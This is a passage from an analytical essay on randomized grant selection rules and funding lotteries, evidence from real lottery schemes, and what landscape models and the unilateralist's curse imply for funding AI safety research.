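Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, found several defects in these designs. When a funder sets a bar and then draws lots, a clearly better proposal can lose while a clearly worse one wins. With the bar at 90 in the example, A can lose to F, although A's lowest score is 60 points above F's highest. The Swiss rule relies on a complete model of the probabilities, but a funder that trusts such a model has no need to draw lots. Under both designs, a tiny change in one proposal's estimate can also turn a set of certain winners into a draw among all applicants.

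Goldberg and colleagues' own rule, MERIT, starts with a range for each proposal, such as the gap between its lowest and highest scores. If two ranges overlap, either proposal could be the better one, and MERIT doesn't assume how likely each possibility is. It sets the proposals' chances of winning to maximise the expected number of truly best proposals funded under the least favourable ranking that the ranges allow. For example, if two proposals with overlapping ranges compete for one grant, a funder that picks one may choose the worse one, while a coin toss gives the better one a 50 per cent chance, whichever it is. MERIT also never funds a proposal while rejecting another whose range lies entirely above the funded proposal's range.

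In the ten-project example, MERIT always funds A and B because they are among the best four in every possible ranking. The ranges of C, D, E, F and G all overlap, so each has a 40 per cent chance of getting one of the other two grants. The expected total is 748, slightly higher than for any design in the table.

However, the Swiss rule would produce the same result if it used these ranges instead of its usual intervals. G gets its chance because the ranges reflect the referees' disagreement.

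Wider intervals don't always help unfamiliar proposals, though. Goldberg and colleagues compared the two rules on 353 real Swiss proposals. With the foundation's usual intervals, both rules funded about 28 per cent outright and sent between 3 and 4 per cent to a draw. The researchers then widened the intervals by filling in missing scores with the lowest and highest possible values. With these intervals, both rules funded only 5 per cent outright and sent 27 per cent to the draw, but still rejected about 68 per cent without a draw, almost the same share as before. Most of the proposals added to the draw would have been funded outright under the usual intervals, and only about two would have been rejected.

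Under both MERIT and the Swiss rule, an applicant's chances can fall when the funder has more money. Suppose two leading proposals compete for one grant, so each has a 50 per cent chance. With a second grant, one of them may become a certain winner, while the other competes with two weaker proposals and has a 33 per cent chance. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no rule can always avoid this and also maximise the worst-case result. In the Swiss data, some proposals' chances under the foundation's rule fell from 75 to 52 per cent when the number of grants rose from 89 to 90.

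A year later, the same researchers proposed another rule in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) to avoid sudden jumps in an applicant's chance of funding at the edges of a draw group. In their example, eight applicants compete for two grants. One applicant wins outright, and two others each have a 50 per cent chance of the second grant. If one reviewer gives a fourth applicant one more point, that applicant enters the draw, and their chance jumps from zero to 33 per cent. On real review data, a one-point change in a single review could shift an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points under the older rules.

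The new rule, the Clipped Linear Lottery, makes the chance of winning rise in a straight line with the average score:

chance = slope × score + constant

A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1. The funder chooses the slope, then sets the constant so that the applicants' chances add up to the number of grants. With a slope of 2 and a constant of −0.6, an applicant who scores 0.4 out of 1 has a 20 per cent chance and one who scores 0.7 has an 80 per cent chance. Applicants who score 0.3 or below get no grant, and those who score 0.8 or above are certain to get one.

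This rule is designed to fund the highest-scoring proposals as far as it can while limiting how much any single review can change the chances of funding. Its worst-case loss is close to the lowest that any rule with the same limit can achieve. For a funder that accepts one applicant in five, the gap is at most 25 per cent, unless the limit is very strict. A larger budget never reduces any applicant's chances. But the funder gives up MERIT's guarantee that a clearly better proposal never loses to a clearly worse one.

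The Clipped Linear Lottery doesn't account for disagreement when it uses average scores. In the ten-project example, F and G have the same average, so they always have the same chance of a grant. If chances start to rise at an average of 80, that chance is 15 per cent.

### Why tie-breaks do little exploring

Feliciani and colleagues simulated funding calls with 100 proposals each. Tie-breaking lotteries and ordinary peer review gave nearly the same results. Results for lotteries with a bypass varied widely, depending on the share of grants the draw decided. When it decided 10 per cent of them, the results resembled those of peer review, and when it decided 90 per cent, they resembled those of a lottery among all good proposals. Feliciani and colleagues found no published explanation of how funders choose this percentage.

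These simulations cover one call at a time and score each rule by how closely its results match what the same panel would decide with unlimited time and knowledge, so they can't show whether a lottery leads to discoveries. But they do show that a tie-break hardly changes who gets the money, which matters for the argument for lotteries based on the landscape models.

Triage did well in Avin's model because it paid for projects that the funder couldn't see. A tie-break only chooses among proposals that have nearly won, so a proposal that reviewers mark down heavily for being unfamiliar never reaches the draw. A funder that adopts a tie-break therefore can't expect the gains that triage produced in the simulations.

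The case for using a lottery to break ties is that an open draw costs less than a panel debate and makes the role of chance explicit. Avin argues that when a panel debates the proposals in the middle of the ranking, its decisions are already so variable and unpredictable that the debate works much like a random number generator.

A lottery among proposals that clear a quality bar can support more exploration if unfamiliar work can clear the bar. New Zealand's scheme comes closest to this. *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment*, a set of slides by the statistician Adrian Barnett, lists the scheme's two criteria: the research must be potentially transformative, and the proposal must be exploratory but viable. Reviewers answer yes or no on each, and a proposal enters the draw if most reviewers say yes to both. The bar therefore favours unfamiliar work, and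 no single reviewer can block a proposal. Reviewers still have to recognise that an idea is viable, which triage doesn't require.

A draw before review gives every applicant the same chance of reaching the reviewers, but it does not change the reviewers' preferences. In the ten-project example, G benefits because the draw removes some of its stronger rivals. In the German programme, reviewers still reject about two-thirds of the full proposals, so an unfamiliar idea that gets through the draw still has to do well in an ordinary competition.

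### Time and money

Applicants bear most of the cost of a grant competition. Avin describes a survey of people who applied to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council in March 2012. From their answers, researchers estimated that applicants had spent 550 working years on 3,570 proposals, at a cost equal to 14 per cent of the council's budget. A new proposal took 38 days on average. Ten extra days of work raised the likelihood of success by 2.8 per cent at most.

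A tie-break doesn't reduce the work of applying, because everybody still writes a full proposal, but it can save the panel time. In a 2025 statement quoted in Goldberg and colleagues' 2026 paper, the UK Metascience Unit, a government unit that studies research funding, said that randomisation shortens panel discussions. Panellists can "agree to disagree" about similar proposals instead of looking for arbitrary reasons to separate them. The Swedish research council Formas gave the same reason for adopting a draw in 2026.

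Holding a lottery only among applicants who pass a quality bar may not save them much time either. The contest model predicts that applicants will work less on their proposals under this kind of lottery. But when Mengyao Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants to New Zealand's scheme for a 2020 paper, most said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications.

Holding the lottery before peer review can save much more. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied the 2024 round of the Freiraum programme, which funds new ideas in university teaching. The programme received 6,033 expressions of interest, 5,792 of them eligible. The funder drew 500 of these by lot and received 461 full proposals. Reviewers then chose 152 to fund.

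An expression of interest took the applicant and any collaborators about 11 hours in total, while a full proposal took 72. Luebber and colleagues estimated that the whole process cost €4.2 million, or 8 per cent of the money available. They estimated that an ordinary competition would cost €13.1 million, so drawing lots first would have saved 68 per cent.

The saving is plausible, but its size is uncertain because the ordinary competition never took place. The estimate depends on how many people said in a survey that they would have written a full proposal without a lottery, and only 16 per cent of applicants answered it. Even with the draw, by these averages, about 60 per cent of applicants' time went into expressions of interest that got no further. Times Higher Education's *Research grant simulator says funding lotteries are best* reports on a simulation that also found a draw before the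 full application to be the most cost-effective design.

### What applicants think

Applicants accept lotteries more readily when reviewers have already done some sorting. In the New Zealand survey, 63 per cent considered the draw acceptable for awarding these grants and 25 per cent did not. Support was higher among people who had won. Respondents wanted the funder to exclude ineligible applications and fund outstanding ones directly, so that only equally good proposals entered the draw.

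The Volkswagen Foundation's partly random "Experiment!" scheme, which funded risky ideas, produced similar reactions. Times Higher Education's *German funder sees early success in grant-by-lottery trial* reports that grant recipients thought the draw reduced bias and helped niche subjects, which juries drawn from large disciplines may not appreciate. Recipients are likely to think well of a lottery they have just won, so their opinions are weak evidence of how rejected applicants feel.

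Applicants to the German teaching programme were almost evenly split, with 49.6 per cent preferring to draw lots first and 47.8 per cent preferring an ordinary competition. On workload, 84 per cent favoured the lottery, but only 35 per cent thought it fairer and 25 per cent expected it to fund better projects. Reviewers were also divided, with 52 per cent in favour of the lottery.

### Who wins

Lotteries may also change who gets funded. According to the Volkswagen Foundation, women submitted one in six of the proposals that "Experiment!" funded before 2017 and one in four after it introduced the draw, which matched their share of applicants. Women's participation also rose in the last rounds, so part of the increase may have come from more women applying.

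In the Freiraum programme, women made up 38 per cent of award winners in 2022, before the lottery was introduced, and about 47 per cent in each of the next two years. Their share of applicants rose from 41 to 45 per cent. Luebber and colleagues tested only for an increase, and the changes among winners would not be significant at the usual level in an ordinary two-sided test. In 2022 the foundation also accepted applications on a first-come, first-served basis before reviewing them. This may have put off people with less free time, so the comparison doesn't show how holding a lottery before review differs from ordinary peer review.

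### Whether lotteries find more

None of these trials measured discoveries. The closest result is that the Freiraum reviewers found the proposals about as good as they had expected. That is reassuring, but they were judging written plans for teaching projects and had no second group of proposals for comparison. *Assessment lotteries*, a guide from the international coalition for reforming research assessment (CoARA), says the effect of lotteries "remains largely unknown".

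Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *Reply to “Funding by Lottery”*, point out that lotteries create new opportunities to study how funding affects researchers. Since chance separates the winners from the losers, any later difference between the two groups beyond random variation should come from the grant. But this comparison wouldn't show whether a lottery selects better projects than a panel does.

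To answer that question, a funder would have to use both methods on similar proposals and follow the results for years. It could, for example, randomly split the applications to one call, then have a panel choose winners from one half and draw lots for the other. Studying existing tie-breaks would take far too long. Such a comparison can require about 200 projects per method, and the Swiss fellowship scheme, with four lottery winners a round, would need 50 rounds to produce that many.

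## What do the models imply for AI safety philanthropy?

Avin's simulation has one funder whose choices shape a whole field. AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, resembles this more than most fields do, because a single organisation supplies most of its philanthropic money. But Avin had national science agencies in mind, and AI safety funding differs from the simulation in some ways that strengthen the case for a lottery and others that weaken it.

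### Who pays for AI safety work

The largest AI safety funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its two funds that cover AI safety list 226 public grants for 2025, worth about $400 million. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for the narrower category of technical research, security, and bringing new people into the field, up from $168 million in 2024. Coefficient expects this figure to pass $1 billion in 2026. That would match its giving to all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

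| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Grants | Average grant | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Foundation-like adviser with about 70 staff on AI safety | $400m | 226 | $1.8m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | $60m | Not listed | – | $350m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds paid for by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35m | 89 | $390,000 | $30m |
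| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit | $30m | Not listed | – | $100m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | 27 | $370,000 | $20m |
| Manifund | Platform where individuals make grants independently | $6m | 234 | $26,000 | $6m |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | 0 | – | $250m |

These figures are rough, because some funders give through others, so the table counts some money twice, and about $5 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total went to other causes. With a few smaller funders included, Coefficient supplied a little over 70 per cent of the 2025 total. Its share is expected to fall to about 55 per cent in 2026, because others are growing even faster.

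Coefficient has a much smaller share of the decisions than of the money. Manifund made more grants than Coefficient in 2025 with less than 2 per cent of the money. If exploration depends on how many different projects get started, small funders matter more than you would expect from their budgets.

The table also leaves out money that philanthropists don't control. AI companies run their own safety teams, and governments fund some research, for example through Britain's AI Security Institute. These sources may support a project that Coefficient rejects, although a company has little reason to pay for research that would weaken the case for its own products.

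Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and listed its shares in November 2026, may soon provide far more money. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, values the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and its match of those pledges at about $144 billion in total, based on the share price on 23 November. The seven co-founders have also said they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but they are not obliged to.

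Little of this money is available yet. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and that their priorities are unclear. The founders may have to wait up to a year, and the company's fund has announced no timetable. Still, if 1 per cent of the $144 billion went to AI safety, that would be $1.4 billion, comparable to the total Coefficient expects to commit to the field in 2026.

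### A funder that looks for its own projects

The funder in Avin's model chooses among proposals that researchers submit, because most science agencies work that way. Coefficient accepts applications too, but it finds most of its grants through its own research. When its staff think an organisation should exist, they try to get someone to start it, and in 2026 they launched Project Tailwind, a programme to find founders.

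In principle, this can beat a lottery, because an active funder can pay someone to start in an unexplored area instead of hoping that a newcomer will propose it. But a funder can commission only what it has thought of. Most newcomers in Avin's simulation propose projects that the funder can't see, and a funder that worked only by invitation would rarely hear from people like them. A lottery among invited proposals would not help, because they all start in areas the funder can already see. This mismatch therefore weakens the case for a lottery among the projects Coefficient already considers and strengthens the case for open applications.

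EA Funds, which gives small grants on behalf of many donors, makes a similar argument. It expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to projects it would not have known to ask for. Its Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants after 2017, totaling just under $35 million and averaging about $43,000. In 2026 EA Funds closed that fund and opened a similar one, the Transformative AI Fund, with about $1 million to start, roughly a thousandth of what Coefficient expects to commit that year.

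Coefficient Giving also backs people more than the funder in Avin's model does. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient says it wants to fund teams generously when it believes in them. Avin's results don't cover funders of this kind. If real teams differ in ability and their records show it, merit selection should do better than it does in the model.

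### Newcomers and turnover

In Sakamoto's model, the lottery did slightly better than baseline funding once about one newcomer in five came from outside the field. AI safety probably exceeds that share, since it recruits from mathematics, computer science, law and other fields. But many recruits enter through training programmes that teach the field's existing lines of research, so a physicist who spends three months in one may still start on problems close to those everyone else is studying.

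Turnover matters more, because Avin's lottery explores largely by replacing researchers. Nothing similar happens in AI safety, whose main funder has increased its spending about sixfold in two years. Most existing groups keep their funding, and a rejected applicant can try another funder or get a job at an AI company. A lottery would therefore bring in fewer new projects than the simulation suggests. But a funder with a rising budget can pay for unfamiliar work without cutting familiar work.

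### How much the funder can see

Avin's map has 200 possible projects for every research group. Nobody has counted the possible projects in AI safety. But the field is young and its subject is broad, so there are probably many unexplored projects for each researcher, which favours exploration.

AI may change this. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. If AI can similarly speed up safety research, each group will cover more of the map, and a funder that follows past results will see more of it too. But new AI systems also create new safety problems and make some old ones irrelevant. These new problems may help the lottery less than the randomly placed new hills on Avin's map do, because problems with a widely used AI system are easier to notice.

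It is also unclear how far from past work Coefficient can judge a proposal. In Avin's model, the lottery lost its clear advantage over merit selection when the vision range reached four squares. Coefficient's specialists talk to applicants at length, so they may be able to judge proposals further from past work than a panel that reads 50 in two days. They recently approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics, to start an institute that draws top mathematicians into AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation. Merit selection in the model could never fund a project that far from past work.

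But funders in any field recognize a Fields Medal. An unknown mathematician with the same plan would have had to rely on the plan alone. The case shows that reputation can draw a funder's attention to unfamiliar ideas, an effect the model leaves out. It doesn't show how Coefficient treats such ideas when they come from people without a reputation.

Neither simulation includes the time a funder spends choosing what to fund. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint on doing more. Two hundred extra small grants would nearly double the number it made in 2025, and would take a great deal of staff time if each took as long to investigate as a large one. This favors selection methods that take little staff time, and a lottery is one of the quickest.

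### Fifty years or two

Avin's simulation runs for 50 years, but Lifland and colleagues all expect that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right, a two-year grant that starts now may end in a very different world, and the funder may never get to use what it learned from the grant.

The earlier example shows how much the number of remaining rounds matters. In it, a funder makes ten grants a round, and finding a hill raises the value of later projects from 5 to 15. With one round left, spending two grants on unseen work loses 8 units. With two rounds left, searching in the first yields 111 units on average, compared with 100 for known work alone. Two rounds are therefore enough if the hill is high, but its projects must be worth about 9.2 each to break even, nearly twice as much as known work.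 In the five-round search, they had to be worth only about a third more.

The funder doesn't know how many rounds it has. Suppose there will be either one or five. Searching loses 8 units in the first case and gains about 133 in the second, so it has a positive expected gain if the chance of five rounds is above 6 per cent. But a funder may think its work matters more if time is short. If each unit is worth ten times as much in the one-round case, the chance of five rounds has to be above 38 per cent for searching to be the better choice.

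Short timelines therefore weaken the case for exploration but don't remove it. They also favor quicker forms of exploration, because the example depends on the number of rounds, not years. A funder that learns something from a three-month pilot can run four rounds before the end of 2027. Manifund can pay within days, and Lightcone Commons, a new fund, plans four rounds a year. Some research can't show results that quickly, and a funder that relies on pilots will neglect it.

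Sakamoto's results for closed fields suggest the same thing, since a larger competitive share worked better in the short run and a smaller one in the long run. Coefficient hedges by having one team plan for transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did) to arrive within a few years, while its other teams spread their work across several possible timelines.

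### Projects that do harm

The lowest value a project can have in Avin's model is zero, but an AI safety project can do net harm. It might give AI developers a technique that makes their systems more dangerous, publicise a way to misuse those systems, or discredit a good policy by attaching it to a bad campaign.

This weakens Gillies's argument that paying for a hopeless programme is a cheap mistake, because a harmful programme can do damage worth far more than its budget. Suppose that in the ten-grant example 5 per cent of unseen projects each do 60 units of damage. An unseen project is then worth −2 on average instead of 1, and a round of searching gives up 14 units instead of 8. A draw among all applicants would need a safety check first, and the reviewers would need to recognise dangers in unfamiliar work, a kind of judgement that a lottery is supposed to make unnecessary.

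A landscape model for AI safety would need at least three changes. Some squares would have negative values, a few would be worth hundreds of times as much as the rest, and some discoveries would change the value of many projects at once, for instance by showing that a popular method makes AI systems better at hiding their faults.

If some projects could do harm, that counts against a lottery without screening. If projects differ greatly in value, the case for exploration is stronger when experts tend to overlook the best ones, like project G in Brezis's example, and the case for concentrating funding is stronger when experts can recognise them. If a discovery can overturn estimates of other projects' value, it would be valuable to fund critics of the main approaches, who may struggle to get money from a funder that has backed those approaches. A modeller could base the size of such reversals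 on how much GiveWell, a charity evaluator, has revised its detailed published estimates over the years.

### When a draw is hard to beat

Supporters of random choice sometimes cite models from outside science. In 2010 Alessandro Pluchino and colleagues simulated a company and found that it did better when it promoted people at random than when it promoted the best performers. The result depends on the assumption that performance in the old job does not predict performance in the new one.

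Under that assumption, promoting someone is like rerolling a die. A reroll averages 3.5, so rerolling sixes loses points, rerolling ones gains them, and rerolling dice chosen at random makes no difference on average. This is why the lottery beat merit selection, and why promoting the worst performers beat both. A funder should draw a lesson from this only if it believes that a research group's past work does not predict its future work.

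Models like this show that a lottery can outperform a sensible-looking rule, but whether a particular philanthropist should use one depends heavily on details such as the quality of the applicants and what the funder learns from its grants. A more practical approach is to start from a specific grant programme, consider how each award affects later ones, and estimate how much work it would take to allow for those effects explicitly. A lottery becomes attractive if that would be too much work.

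Avin has suggested three conditions that make a lottery harder to beat: the funder doesn't know what other funders will do, it waits a long time for feedback, and people disagree deeply about how to judge the options.

AI safety meets the last condition well, since researchers disagree even about which dangers are most serious. It has met the first only partly, because a small funder can usually find out what Coefficient supports. A wave of new donors would make this harder. Slow feedback makes careful planning difficult, which favours a lottery, but it also delays the lessons that make exploration worthwhile. If those lessons arrive after transformative AI, the funder gains nothing from having explored.

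### An illustrative budget

The following figures are assumptions that illustrate what an exploration programme would have to achieve. Five per cent of $400 million is $20 million, which pays for 200 grants of $100,000. Suppose these grants do half as much good per dollar as Coefficient's usual ones. They would then do as much good as $10 million of usual grants, so to break even they must together open up new directions worth another $10 million.

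One success among the 200 grants could be enough to cover the programme's cost. If each grant has a 1 per cent chance of opening a new research direction, the programme will open two on average, and each must be worth $5 million for the programme to break even. The programme still has a 13 per cent chance of opening none. If one of the 200 grants also does $10 million of harm, the new directions must be worth $20 million in total.

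The value of a new research direction depends on how much money follows it. If grants in that direction do 20 per cent more good than the grants they replace, a gain of $10 million requires moving $50 million there. Fifty million dollars is a lot for most funders but only about 5 per cent of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. The expected growth in funding therefore strengthens the case for exploring now, because more money could later go to directions found through small grants. This holds only if the money arrives in time and the new donors pay attention to the results.

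Nobody has measured how much good the small grants do compared with the usual ones, and the calculation is most sensitive to the assumption that they do half as much. If they do only a quarter as much, the new directions must be worth $15 million, and if they do just as much, exploration costs nothing.

The sum is the same however the funder picks the 200 projects, so it doesn't require a lottery. A lottery would add unbiased evidence about such projects, but comparing it with expert selection would take roughly another 200 grants.

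### Other ways to spread the money

The $20 million would give 800 people $25,000 each if it were spent as baseline funding. That would be enough for some work, as EA Funds says a first grant of that size often decides whether a pilot goes ahead. It would not pay for experiments that need a lot of computing power, or cover a salary for long.

Equal grants also require a list of who counts as a researcher. A university system has one, but AI safety includes many independent researchers and people who hope to join the field. If anyone could claim $25,000 by submitting a plausible plan, many people would soon use AI tools to write one. A lottery for $100,000 grants would have the same problem, so both schemes need a way to check that applicants are serious.

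Independent regranting, which Manifund uses, avoids some of this trouble. Each regrantor gets a budget and can fund a project without persuading anyone else. They can support people they know from their own work, including people who would never apply to a foundation. How much exploration this produces depends on how much the regrantors differ. If five regrantors each understand a tenth of the field and their knowledge is independent, together they cover about 41 per cent. If they all know the same people and read the same papers, they cover 10 per cent.

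The Survival and Flourishing Fund keeps its experts' opinions separate in another way. In its S-process, several recommenders each estimate how much good an organisation would do with its first dollars and with further ones. Software uses these estimates to work out how each recommender would spend a share of the money, and the donors decide how much weight to give each recommender.

Suppose one recommender rates project P at 10 and two others rate it at 0, while all three rate project Q at 5. P averages 3.3, so a panel that ranks projects by average score would fund Q first. In the S-process, the first recommender's share of the money can still go to P. This works like a golden ticket with a budget, and Wang's doubts about lone supporters apply to it too. An advantage of the S-process is that recommenders discuss their reasons and can change their estimates.

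All these methods use more knowledge than a draw does, but they also inherit more of the experts' shared mistakes. If everyone in AI safety wrongly dismisses some approach, regrantors and recommenders from inside the field will mostly dismiss it too, while a draw with light screening would fund it in proportion to how many people apply to work on it.

### Would a second large funder help?

A donor with billions to give could pass the money to Coefficient or help build a rival of similar size. There are several arguments for a rival. Many AI safety organisations could not replace Coefficient's money if they lost it, so one official's doubtful judgement can decide whether they survive. Some plan their strategy around what Coefficient will think, which narrows what they propose before anyone reviews it. Relying on a single funder also leaves the field exposed if that funder fails. In 2022 the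 cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and its foundation, then a fast-growing source of money for the field, collapsed with it.

An organisation set up to assess grants of $100 million will rarely be good at assessing grants of $100,000. Coefficient also may not be able to grow fast enough. If donors wanted to spend 5 per cent of Anthropic's $144 billion each year, they would need to spend $7.2 billion, about seven times what Coefficient directed to all causes in 2025.

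Avin's model gives less support than one might expect for having more than one funder. In the model, the community's past projects determine what any funder can see, so two funders that both picked the best visible projects would make the same choices as one funder with twice the money. The second funder helps only if it judges differently. If each has a 30 per cent chance of backing a good but unfamiliar project, the project's chance of being funded rises to 51 per cent when their judgements are independent, but stays at 30 per cent when they always agree.

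This is a real worry, because a new foundation would probably hire experienced grantmakers from the existing ones. It might pay more for the same people and make the same choices, or hire less experienced people and make worse choices for a few years. Donors from Anthropic are also similar to one another, since their fortunes depend on the same share price and many of them have worked on the same approach to AI.

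Funders that do judge differently create another danger. When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) illustrate this general problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* with the case of Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a couple of dozen rabbits imported into Australia in 1859. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have imported rabbits but had not.

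In their model, each of *N* people estimates the value of an action with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the action is harmful and each person has a chance *p* of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that somebody acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

The errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, *p* is about 16 per cent, and with four people the chance that somebody acts is already about 50 per cent. The problem comes only from the number of people who can say yes, since nobody in the model is selfish or biased.

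The same assumptions show how different arrangements of funders would treat a good project worth 1 and a harmful one worth −1.

| Who decides | Chance that the good project gets money | Chance that the harmful one does |
|---|---|---|
| One funder, one approver | 84% | 16% |
| One funder, two approvers who must both agree | 71% | 3% |
| Four funders, one approver each | Over 99% | 50% |
| Four funders, two approvers each | 99% | 10% |
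| Four funders that act on their average estimate | 98% | 2% |

A typical grant from Coefficient now needs approval from one person besides the main investigator, so the second row describes it best. But two colleagues who discuss a grant don't make independent errors, so the real figures would lie between the first two rows.

The table shows the danger of having a single funder as well as that of having several. With one funder and two approvers, a good project has a 29 per cent chance of getting nothing. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this reverse of the curse, in which one person can prevent something good, and give the example of a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council, which can veto a resolution that all the others support.

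One remedy requires no communication. Each person acts only if their estimate of an action's value is well above zero, because being the one who acts suggests that they were too optimistic. If the actions' true values also follow a bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. A small funder that knows larger ones have rejected a project could apply the same reasoning, but it should first find out why they rejected it. If they thought it too small or never looked at it, their refusal is little evidence that the project is harmful.

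*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support a general rule of conformity, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. Many valuable things began with someone who ignored the majority, as Gillies's cases also suggest. How far this applies to AI safety depends on how many of the projects other funders reject are dangerous rather than just unpromising, and there are no good figures for that.

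In the last row of the table, funders that share their estimates back nearly every good project and almost no harmful ones, but this result assumes that their errors are unrelated. If the funders all dislike unfamiliar work, averaging their estimates will preserve that bias, and four funders that always follow their average explore no more than one does. Funders could get much of the benefit by pooling their judgements about whether a project is dangerous and letting each funder decide for itself whether it is promising.
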